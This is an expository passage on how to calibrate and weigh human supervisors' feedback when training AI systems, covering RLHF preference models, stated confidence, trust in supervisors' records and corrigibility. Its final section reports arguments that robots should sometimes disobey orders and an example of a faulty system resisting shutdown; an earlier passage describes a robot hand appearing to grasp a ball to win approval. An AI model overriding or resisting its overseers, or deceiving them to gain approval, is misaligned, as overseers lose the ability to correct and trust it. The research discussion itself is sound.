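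Suppose three supervisors rely on the same textbook, which is right about 70% of the items. Each gives the book's answer on 90% of items and makes independent slips on the rest. Any two of them agree on 82% of items, so the agreement formula estimates each one's accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 66%. Adding a fourth supervisor who used the same book would not expose the problem, because the agreement rates would still be consistent. The formula correctly measures how often the supervisors follow the book, but their labels alone can't show whether the book is right.

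Twenty-five questions with known answers would probably be enough to reveal the error. A supervisor with 66% accuracy should get about 16 or 17 of them right, while one with 90% accuracy would get 17 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time.

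## What changes when the feedback is a preference?

The supervisors so far have mostly labeled facts, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers of language models also rely on labels that record a preference between two outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), supervisors see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score called its reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common variant that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

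Both methods usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(*β* × (*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

*r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and sigmoid is another name for expit, the function that turns log odds into a probability. The parameter *β* measures how closely the supervisor's choices follow the rewards. When *β* is zero, the supervisor picks at random. When it is very high, they almost always pick the response with the higher reward. Some researchers instead use a temperature, equal to 1/*β*.

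### Decisive supervisors and large differences

The rewards and *β* enter the formula only as a product, so quite different explanations predict the same choices:

| *β* | Reward gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 90% |

Doubling *β* and halving every reward leaves the probability of each choice unchanged, so even a million choices could not show whether the supervisor is decisive about small differences or erratic about large ones. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that choices identify only the reward gap divided by the noise. The same ambiguity appears when researchers simulate less reliable supervisors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving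 every difference in quality. After either change, a simulated supervisor that had labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time.

For a single supervisor with a constant *β*, this hardly matters. The ranking of responses is the same at any scale, and developers can offset the scale when they set the strength of the penalty, *τ*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, training ideally multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/*τ*). If all the rewards are twice as large as they should be, doubling *τ* gives the same language model.

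### What exaggeration does to the rewards

Suppose the supervisor also reports how sure they are. With *β* fixed at 1, "99% sure that A is better" implies a reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. If the supervisor is right only 75% of the time when they report 99%, the gap should be about 1.1. With *τ* = 1, a language model that started out giving the two responses equally often would give A 99% of the time under the larger gap and 75% of the time under the smaller one.

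A supervisor who inflates the log odds of every report by the same factor stretches the reward scale, and a stronger penalty corrects that. Uneven exaggeration does more damage because it can reverse a ranking, which no setting of the penalty can undo. Suppose two supervisors disagree about a pair, with the first 99% sure of A and the second 80% sure of B. A reward model fitted to both reports with log loss settles on their average, a 59.5% chance that A is better. If the first supervisor's 99% should have been 75%, the average would be 47.5%, and B would get the higher reward. The same thing can happen with one supervisor who exaggerates about some topics and not others, because the reward model has to generalise across all of them.

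Asking people only which option they prefer avoids exaggerated reports, but it also removes most of the information about how strongly they prefer it. In principle, the reward model could learn the strength of a preference from how often people choose A over B. But each pair usually gets only one label or a handful, so the model has to infer the strength by generalising between similar pairs.

### How sure, and how much better?

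"I'm 99% sure that A is better" and "A is much better" mean different things, but Bradley-Terry converts one into the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone will choose the better response in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements the same large reward gap. Conversely, a supervisor may be only 50% sure which of two drug doses is safe, even though the difference between them could be fatal.

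Some methods still treat confidence in a choice as a measure of how much the choice matters. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), researchers state their confidence in each choice, and the evaluation weights that choice by 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the stated probability that the first option is better. A choice made with 99% confidence gets a weight of 0.98, one made with 75% gets 0.5, and one made with 50% gets 0. If someone says 99% when they should say 75%, their choice counts almost twice as much as it should. A high-stakes comparison with no clear winner doesn't count at all.

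Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best language model from choices between responses alone. Their proof uses two language models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then make identical choices but want different models, so a method that uses only their choices cannot find the best model for both.

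Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask supervisors how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and the supervisors said that stating an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing. To test whether the amounts reflected real preferences, they asked supervisors to choose between two whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model that the supervisor preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

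This test is useful because it lets us check reports of preference strength against something like a known answer. If a supervisor values one medical correction more than two spelling corrections combined, they should prefer the model that makes the medical correction to the one that makes both spelling corrections.

The benefits were smaller with ordinary fine-tuning. On new comparisons, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison was weighted by its stated amount, the method trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the other scored 52.8%. The method trained on amounts did worse on matters of style, as one would expect if it gave them less weight.

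Supervisors paid no real money, so they could inflate the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each supervisor's amounts by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of doubling every figure. But this also removes any real difference in how much supervisors care, and it can't correct for someone who inflates only the amounts for a favourite cause.

### Do strength ratings help in practice?

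Most projects ask for something simpler than an amount of money, such as whether A is "slightly" or "much" better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of such ratings. It groups comparisons, for example by supervisor, ranks those in each group by strength, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to stronger preferences. A supervisor who calls everything "much better" can't dominate the others, because the method never compares ratings between groups. As with isotonic regression, the size of the exaggeration doesn't matter as long as the order is right.

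They tried three signals of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared language model responses, with four people judging each pair. The table shows the change in accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, compared with standard Bradley-Terry training.

| Signal of strength | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four people | 3.0 points better |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
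| Time taken to respond | No useful signal |

Agreement between people was much more useful than how strong they said their preferences were. With it, the method matched standard training using about 30% fewer comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues think stated strength did poorly partly because it is noisy, and partly because a ranking needs comparisons with different ratings, and there were often too few of these. Response times may have failed because supervisors were also answering other questions.

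Strength ratings might also help with the scale ambiguity. Khorasani and colleagues treat each rating as a margin that the reward gap should exceed. In one version of their model, a comparison's score is the reward gap minus the margin, divided by a noise scale *q* shared by all comparisons on the same prompt. They prove that known margins determine *q* only if the margins can't be written as differences between numbers assigned to the individual responses.

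Suppose a supervisor prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they are the differences between 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The rewards can account for these margins whatever the value of *q*, so ratings that add up perfectly don't help to determine it. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist for A, B and C. Subtracting the first two scores from the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves 1/*q*.

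This result assumes that the margins are in the right units. If the supervisor doubles every margin, the estimates of *q* and of all the reward gaps double too, so exaggerated margins bring the ambiguity back. The calculation also needs several comparisons per prompt, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data had only one distinct pair. They therefore learn a single function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and warn that it may not measure the supervisors' noise. Their best method still beat DPO on 65% to 68% of prompts, with another reward model as the judge. But that method also adjusts for response length, so the result is not evidence that it found the right scale.

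### What would make a preference correct?

Recalibration needs an answer to compare the supervisor's reported confidence with. If the supervisor's word settles the matter, as in Coyne's authority role, no such answer exists. Even so, "99% sure that I prefer A" can be wrong in at least two ways. The supervisor might choose differently after more thought, or most other people might disagree.

The first possibility suggests asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better".

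If each repeat is an independent choice with the same probabilities, someone who picks their usual favourite a fraction *p* of the time will agree with themselves on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of pairs. Solving for *p* gives about 85% for "much better" and 71% for "slightly better", or log odds of 1.7 and 0.9. This provides a rough calibration map for preferences without an outside answer key. However, with so few comparisons, the difference between the two ratings could easily be due to chance, and three days may be too short for a first impression to become a considered view. Because consistency was low, the researchers dropped the "slightly better" pairs and kept 291 clear preferences for their experiments.

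*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and some come from people who had no preference beforehand. In the last case, the labeler's confidence can't be right or wrong because there was no preference to measure, so the best correction is probably to ignore the label.

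The other possible target is the population. "80% B" is then calibrated if, across all pairs given that figure, an average of 80% of people choose B. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to judge pairs of responses this way, using 50,000 votes in each of two methods. One method trained on the averages of ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts. The other used a single vote on each of 50,000 prompts, with a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the judge's stated probability for B and *y* is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. As with log loss, the judge scores best on average by stating the true probability, so it can learn the split without seeing two votes on the same pair.

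The table compares these methods with asking the judge for a probability and with temperature scaling, which divides the judge's log odds by a single number fitted to other data. Squared error measures the distance from the actual split of votes. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: calibration error | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
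| Asking for a probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Training on averages of ten votes | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Training on single votes | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Training on single votes gave the lowest squared error for both models. For Gemma, though, temperature scaling had a slightly lower calibration error while fitting only one number. Votes on different prompts also helped more than extra votes on the same prompt. The main weakness is that almost all the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered in the role of randomly chosen personas. The results show that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but that distribution may not match real people's.

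### When finer ratings repay the effort

Estimating a population's preferences from a few people's answers is expensive, and whether a more sophisticated way of combining the answers reduces the cost depends on the rating scale. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale, and the researchers also converted the answers to coarser scales. They then used answers from up to 20 people to predict the distribution of answers from the other 19.

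With yes/no answers, a model trained to combine the individual answers was hardly any better than a simple average pulled slightly towards a prior guess. With a five-point scale, the model needed about 44% fewer people to match the average, and with an 11-point scale about 54% fewer.

The average does worse on fine scales because it discards information. It predicts how many people will answer +3 or higher only from how many in the sample did, so an answer of +2 counts the same as −5, even though +2 is a better sign that others will reach +3. A trained model can use that difference and can also learn how particular people use the scale. Yes/no answers don't contain this extra information. So a project that collects only choices can probably use simple averaging, while one that collects finer ratings should also model how people use them. The study concerned social attitudes in one country,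 and the benefits of modeling may differ for comparisons of chatbot responses.

### Temperatures for people and groups

A reward model that treats all supervisors alike assumes they share one *β*. The statistical review describes a common extension that gives each supervisor their own *β*. The overall scale is still arbitrary, but the ratios between supervisors are not. If two people judge the same pairs and the log odds of the second person's choices are always half those of the first, the second person has half the *β*, whatever units the rewards are in. The system can then give the first person's choices more weight or send that person more questions.

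One number per person is crude, since someone may be reliable about code and erratic about poetry. Recent models listed in the review let *β* vary with the type of prompt or the supervisor's background. *PEBS* (2026) applies the hierarchical approach described earlier to RLHF, pulling each supervisor's calibration parameters towards the group's. It argues that the usual pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches nobody in the data.

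Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, learned a temperature for each group of labels that reflect similar values. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of about 169,000 comparisons and measured calibration by the slope of a line fitted to predicted and observed choice rates. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope above 1 means underconfidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Average slope across groups |
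|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| Separate output for each value group | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Group temperatures and group-specific rewards | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The improvements are modest and can't be attributed entirely to the temperatures, because the best method also learned different rewards for each group. The slope measures only how well the model predicts people's choices, not whether those people were overconfident.

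A low *β* can also result from real disagreement. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each response beats each other response half the time, exactly as if everyone were guessing. If each person compares only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish disagreement from guessing. Asking people to pick the best of all three would distinguish them, because guessers would sometimes pick B and these people never would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise choices can't identify the hidden types in a mix of supervisors, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

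### Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

Choices don't determine the scale of the rewards and, more worryingly, they don't determine the sign either. Reversing the sign of *β* and of every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so people who usually choose what they like would produce the same data as people who usually choose what they dislike. Developers rule out the second possibility by requiring *β* to be positive, much as inference from agreement has to assume that supervisors are mostly better than chance.

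Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to work out what they want. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. Any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because the planner might produce the same actions whatever the rewards are. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some possible reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst case.

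Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also can't determine whether a person wants an outcome or its opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the description.

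Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language in which to measure simplicity. They only conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex, and support this with evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. But the sign problem alone rules out simplicity as a general solution.

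*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, argues that explanations with identical predictions are equally good in physics, where they are interchangeable in practice, but not when they explain preferences. Two accounts of what a person wants can agree about everything the person will do and still recommend different actions to a system trying to help.

The same problem affects confidence reports. Suppose a supervisor says they are "99% sure" that they prefer A, then chooses B a week later. They may have been overconfident about a stable preference, their preference may have changed, or the second choice may have been a mistake. The reversal is consistent with all three explanations, but only the first is a reason to discount the supervisor's next "99%".

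### Which assumptions restore an answer?

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which desires are plausible and what counts as a mistake. A learning system needs some of these assumptions too, because it can't infer them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a system given a small set can learn the rest from data.

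Bradley-Terry is one such assumption, and as Demski objected, it fails where errors are more common than correct choices. A less restrictive option is to use questions where everyone agrees on what counts as success. If we assume that people taking a quiz want to be right, their wrong answers reveal the planner's errors. The system can then apply the same corrections to preference questions, if people make similar errors on both. That is a substantial assumption, because calibration varies a lot even between kinds of factual question.

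Information about how someone reached a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. Her call is consistent with two opposite motives. She may want the money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above half or below it. Because she is human, we would first need to know what her brain states represent.

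A more practical kind of information is what supervisors believed they were judging. In an early experiment, supervisors watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the supervisors approved. A system that treats this approval as a judgment of what the hand actually did learns that hovering in front of the ball is good. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating it as approval of the grasp that the supervisors thought they saw.

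In their model, a supervisor evaluates behaviour by its features, such as "grasped the ball". The feedback on a video is

Σ (how strongly the supervisor believes the feature is present) × (how much they value it)

with the sum taken over all the features. If the system knows the beliefs, it can solve for the values and then apply them to the features that were really present.

The solution isn't always unique. Suppose supervisors care whether a robot is fast and whether it is careful, and every video makes them believe either that it was both or that it was neither. Their feedback then reveals only the combined value of the two features, so the system can't evaluate a robot that is fast but careless. One video that supervisors believe shows a fast, careless robot would let the system work out the value of each feature. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the supervisors'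 beliefs across all the videos linearly span every combination of features that can really occur.

Nobody has an exact list of the features a supervisor cares about, so Lang and Forré also show that a less exact model can be enough. It must be able to represent every set of values and feedback that the true belief model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

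Their approach separates two errors that a single preference label mixes together. Whether the hand grasped the ball is a matter of fact, which the simulator records. A system could therefore recalibrate "95% sure it grasped the ball" by any of the methods for factual labels, even though it has no such record of how much the supervisor values a grasp. The two medical responses can be treated the same way. Experts can establish which one is accurate, so a system can fit a calibration map to supervisors' confidence about accuracy, leaving only the importance of accuracy as a question of preference.

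## How should a supervisor's record affect trust in later statements?

A learning system seldom knows a supervisor's calibration map for certain, but it can treat the map as another unknown to estimate. It starts with a rough estimate, perhaps based on other supervisors, and updates it with Bayes' rule each time people establish the answer to an item this supervisor has labeled.

Suppose a supervisor's "95%" labels are right either 95% of the time or 75% of the time, and the system starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the supervisor is calibrated. It should then treat the first "95%" label as a probability of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75%, or 91%. After ten such labels, seven have proved right and three wrong.

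| | If calibrated | If overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a label is right | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a label is wrong | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of this record | 0.95⁷ × 0.05³ = 0.000087 | 0.75⁷ × 0.25³ = 0.0021 |

The record is about 24 times as likely if the supervisor is overconfident as if the supervisor is well calibrated. The system started with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of good calibration, so the odds are now about 6 to 1 in favor of overconfidence, a probability of 86%. The system should treat the supervisor's next "95%" as 0.86 × 75% + 0.14 × 95%, or about 78%.

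Most of this change comes from the errors. Each wrong label multiplies the odds that the supervisor is overconfident by 5, while each right one divides them by only 1.27, so it takes nearly seven right labels to offset one wrong one.

Two possibilities are too few for real use. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, this system's estimate would settle at 75% and could never go lower. It would eventually treat a supervisor who is right 90% of the time as calibrated. Allowing a continuous range of accuracies, as the hierarchical models described earlier do, avoids both problems.

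The record also changes how the system should interpret the supervisor's earlier labels. If the system holds 1,000 unchecked "95%" labels from this person, it should expect about 220 of them to be wrong after the check, up from about 90 before it. But 220 is an average over two possibilities, and the real number is probably near 250 (if the supervisor is overconfident) or near 50 (if not). A few more checked answers would help to show which.

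This is a limited form of the reinterpretable feedback that Demski asked for. It requires the system to store each original report, along with who gave it and when. If the system stores only the converted 91%, it can't easily correct the label later. Correcting the label doesn't change a model already trained on the old value, so developers also need to retrain or adjust the model.

### How far should a record carry?

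The ten checked labels might all concern chest X-rays, while the next one concerns a skin condition. The supervisor may have the same habits on both topics, or the X-ray record may be irrelevant to skin conditions. The table shows how the system's interpretation of the next "95%" depends on the chance that the habit carries over, assuming the system returns to its original odds if it doesn't.

| Chance that the habit carries over | Chance of overconfidence on the new topic | Value of "95%" |
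|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 53% | 84% |
| 100% | 86% | 78% |

The system can estimate the first column from supervisors it has checked on both topics. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Psychology students were no better calibrated in their own field than outside it, which suggests that miscalibration is a personal habit. But the Boston radiologists erred in opposite directions on infection and atelectasis, so a correction learned from one condition would have made their judgments of the other less accurate. It is probably safer to carry over the factor by which a supervisor inflates evidence (*c* in the log-odds map) than the bias term *b*, because *b* also depends on how common yes answers are in each topic.

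A supervisor's record is harder to apply to confidence levels that nobody has checked. Suppose the same supervisor now says "99.9%" for the first time. The true probability is 93% if they are overconfident and the log-odds map holds, and 99.9% if they are calibrated. Weighting these by odds of 6 to 1 in favor of overconfidence gives about 94%, so the expected error rate is 6%, sixty times the stated rate.

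Suppose a supervisor's "95%" labels turn out to be right 78% of the time. That record doesn't show how accurate the same supervisor's "99.9%" labels are, so any estimate for them depends on an assumption about how accuracy changes with stated confidence. The supervisor might use "99.9%" only for things they have looked up, in which case it could deserve full trust. Or they might use it for emphasis, in which case it means no more than "95%" and the right value is 78%. It would take about 3,000 "99.9%" labels without a single error to be reasonably sure that their error rate is no higher than 0.1%.

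Disproving calibration is much easier than confirming it. A wrong "99.9%" is about 71 times as likely from the overconfident supervisor as from the calibrated one. If the odds were originally 4 to 1 that the supervisor was calibrated, one such mistake would make them about 18 to 1 that the supervisor was overconfident. Those odds are higher than the odds of overconfidence after three errors in ten statements made at 95%.

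Supervisors can also improve, as people did in the word-pair experiment. If the system treats habits as fixed, our supervisor needs 14 right answers in a row to get back to the original odds. A system can respond faster by giving old answers less weight. If it counts each of the ten checked answers as half an answer, the odds of overconfidence fall from 6 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and the supervisor's "95%" should be read as 84%. But this also discards good evidence about supervisors who haven't changed.

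If the system has information about when a supervisor's reliability might have changed, such as the date of a training course, it can keep separate estimates for before and after. With a single estimate, a run of good answers after the course would raise the estimated reliability of the earlier labels, even though the course did not make those labels any more reliable.

### When does a statement count for nothing, or in reverse?

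A supervisor who claims 95% confidence but is right 78% of the time still provides useful evidence. Being right 78% of the time corresponds to odds of about 3.5 to 1. If two such supervisors make independent errors and both say yes to an item that started at even odds, the probability of yes is about 93%. A statement is uninformative only if the supervisor makes it equally often when it is true and when it is false. If the supervisor makes it more often when it is false, the statement is evidence that it is false.

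Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, ran an experiment on these cases. Participants imagined that they lived on an alien planet and had to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better. Each news station reported how many of its five experts endorsed blue. At a helpful station each expert was right 75% of the time, at a random one 50% and at an opposite one 25%. At a station biased towards blue, each expert endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. The table shows the probability that blue is better, given each report.

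| Experts for blue | Helpful | Random | Opposite | Biased towards blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 96% | 50% | 4% | 68% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.6% | 50% | 0.4% | 95% |

If a station's experts are biased toward blue, a 3-to-2 majority for blue is good evidence for green, because more of them would normally have chosen blue if it were better. Similarly, if a supervisor has a strong habit of saying yes, an answer of only "60% yes" can be evidence for no.

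Schulz and colleagues found that people were generally good at telling the stations apart. They first assumed that a station was helpful, then adjusted roughly as a Bayesian would. When the feedback was noisy, they still learned but struggled to notice bias.

A learning system should be cautious about treating a supervisor's statements as evidence for the opposite. Someone guessing at yes/no questions has a 17% chance of getting three or fewer right out of ten, so a record that bad may just be bad luck. Reversal also works well only when there are two possible answers. If there are ten possible diagnoses, knowing that a supervisor is usually wrong counts against the one they name but gives little information about which of the other nine is correct. A tally of right and wrong answers also can't, by itself, protect against someone who builds a good record in order to mislead later.

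### What if the learner has to be its own answer key?

Judging supervisors by their record requires that someone has checked some of their answers. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, call this an outcome-based strategy. They contrast it with a belief-based strategy, in which the listener judges a source by how plausible its claims seem. If someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you may become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you will also trust the speaker less. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revise their trust in this way spontaneously.

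The strategy is circular, because the learner uses its beliefs to judge the supervisor and then uses that judgement to decide how much the supervisor's statements should change those beliefs. If the learner's beliefs are wrong, it can mistake a correct supervisor for an overconfident one.

Suppose a learner is mistaken about some topic. It gives each item in a series only a 10% chance of being a yes, when in fact they all are. The supervisor is calibrated and correctly says "95% yes" to each one. The learner again starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the supervisor is calibrated, and it can't check any answers. By its own beliefs, the chance that a calibrated supervisor would say this about an item is

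0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

and the chance that an overconfident one would say it is

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30

Each accurate correction therefore multiplies the odds of overconfidence by about 2.1. After four of them, the odds are 5.3 to 1 that the supervisor is overconfident, nearly as high as after the three real errors in the first example. The learner also responds less to each new correction. The first raises its probability of yes for that item from 10% to 53%, but the fifth raises it only from 10% to 28%.

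Every step follows Bayes' rule, but the learner wrongly assumes that its own mistakes are independent from one item to the next. Suppose it assumes instead that it has a 90% chance of being right about the whole topic and a 10% chance of being wrong about all of it. Each item still has a 10% chance of being a yes, but the conclusion reverses.

| Learner's assumption about its own errors | Chance that the supervisor is overconfident, after four corrections | Chance of yes on the fifth item, after the fifth correction |
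|---|---|---|
| Independent from item to item | 84% | 28% |
| Right about everything or wrong about everything | 10% | over 99% |

One mistake by the learner now explains all four disagreements, and this is much more likely than four separate mistakes by the supervisor. Designers should therefore let a learner represent the possibility that it is wrong about a whole topic. This doesn't remove the circularity, since a supervisor with a false belief about the topic would persuade the second learner just as easily. Known answers are still the best remedy, and even one helps. If someone checked one of the four disputed items and found that the supervisor was right, the first learner's odds that the supervisor was overconfident would fall from 5.3 to 1.9. If the supervisor turned out to be right on all four, the odds would be 10 to 1 that the supervisor was calibrated.

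### Corrections that backfire

The supervisor in that example is right at least 75% of the time under both hypotheses, so the learner can discount a correction but never count it in reverse. Many models do allow sources to be wrong more often than right. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, studied an influential one by the philosopher Erik Olsson. It has two steps for each report:

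- Multiply the odds of the claim by *t*/(1−*t*), where *t* is the average of the source's possible reliabilities, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is.
- Multiply the weight of each possible reliability *x* by *xP* + (1−*x*)(1−*P*), where *P* is the probability the learner gave the claim before the report.

Suppose a learner gives a true claim a probability of 10%, and a source keeps presenting new evidence that it is true. The learner starts with the same distribution of trust as in the simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, which averages 67%. The third column of the table follows Olsson's two steps. In the last column, the learner instead tracks the claim and the source's reliability together, so it remembers that the source must be reliable if the claim is true.

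| Report | Trust when it arrives (Olsson) | Belief afterwards (Olsson) | Belief afterwards (tracked together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 67% | 18% | 18% |
| 2nd | 55% | 21% | 25% |
| 3rd | 47% | 19% | 31% |
| 4th | 41% | 14% | 36% |
| 5th | 36% | 8% | 40% |

When the learner updates its trust in the source and its belief in the claim in separate steps, its trust falls below 50% by the third report, so it treats further support for the claim as evidence against it. After five reports, its belief is further from the truth than when it started. A learner that updates both together also lowers its trust in the source, but each report still moves its belief towards the truth. Separate steps lose the connection between trust and belief, but tracking that connection across many claims and sources takes much more computation.

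In their simulations, Hahn and colleagues compared agents who updated their trust in Olsson's way with agents who assumed that every source was right 66% of the time. Both kinds were about equally accurate, so trying to judge the sources helped surprisingly little. But updating trust made the agents more likely to polarise, with some almost certain that a claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Among agents who didn't communicate, only those who updated their trust polarised. Communication increased polarisation for both kinds, and more so in larger networks.

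Belief-based trust did somewhat better when the agents began with some relevant knowledge. That fits the example above, where the damage began with a confident mistake. This suggests that a learning system should judge supervisors by agreement with its own beliefs mainly on topics where those beliefs have already proved reliable against known answers.

### Should a system obey a correction it doubts?

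The problem is more serious when the supervisor tells the system to stop. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", such as switching it off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee who is crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. A system that models human error may conclude that the person giving the order is mistaken, which would give it a reason to resist.

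*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should sometimes disobey people. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In the paper's model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot can follow each order, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is right, acting on the estimate never does worse on average than obeying, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. The eventual gain is larger when the person makes more mistakes, although the robot then takes longer to learn what the person wants.

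A robot's performance depends heavily on whether its model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left some of these things out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that include too much rather than too little.

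Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether a robot should keep obeying. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about the person. It should nearly always be able to find some preferences that make a single order sensible. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better when their models were incomplete, and no worse when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

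Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that this depends on too many things being right. In one example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the system calculate the risky action's worth as 2 + 52*θ*. With that error, the system chooses the risky action whatever it learns about *θ*, so no order can change its choice.

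The risky action loses 50 when *θ* is 1. The faulty system takes this loss in 5% of cases, which averages 2.5 across all cases. It gains at most 2 in any other case, so the person would be better off not using it. Adding an off switch that the system can ignore doesn't change the result, because the faulty system calculates a higher expected payoff from continuing. If the switch overrides the system's decision, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9.

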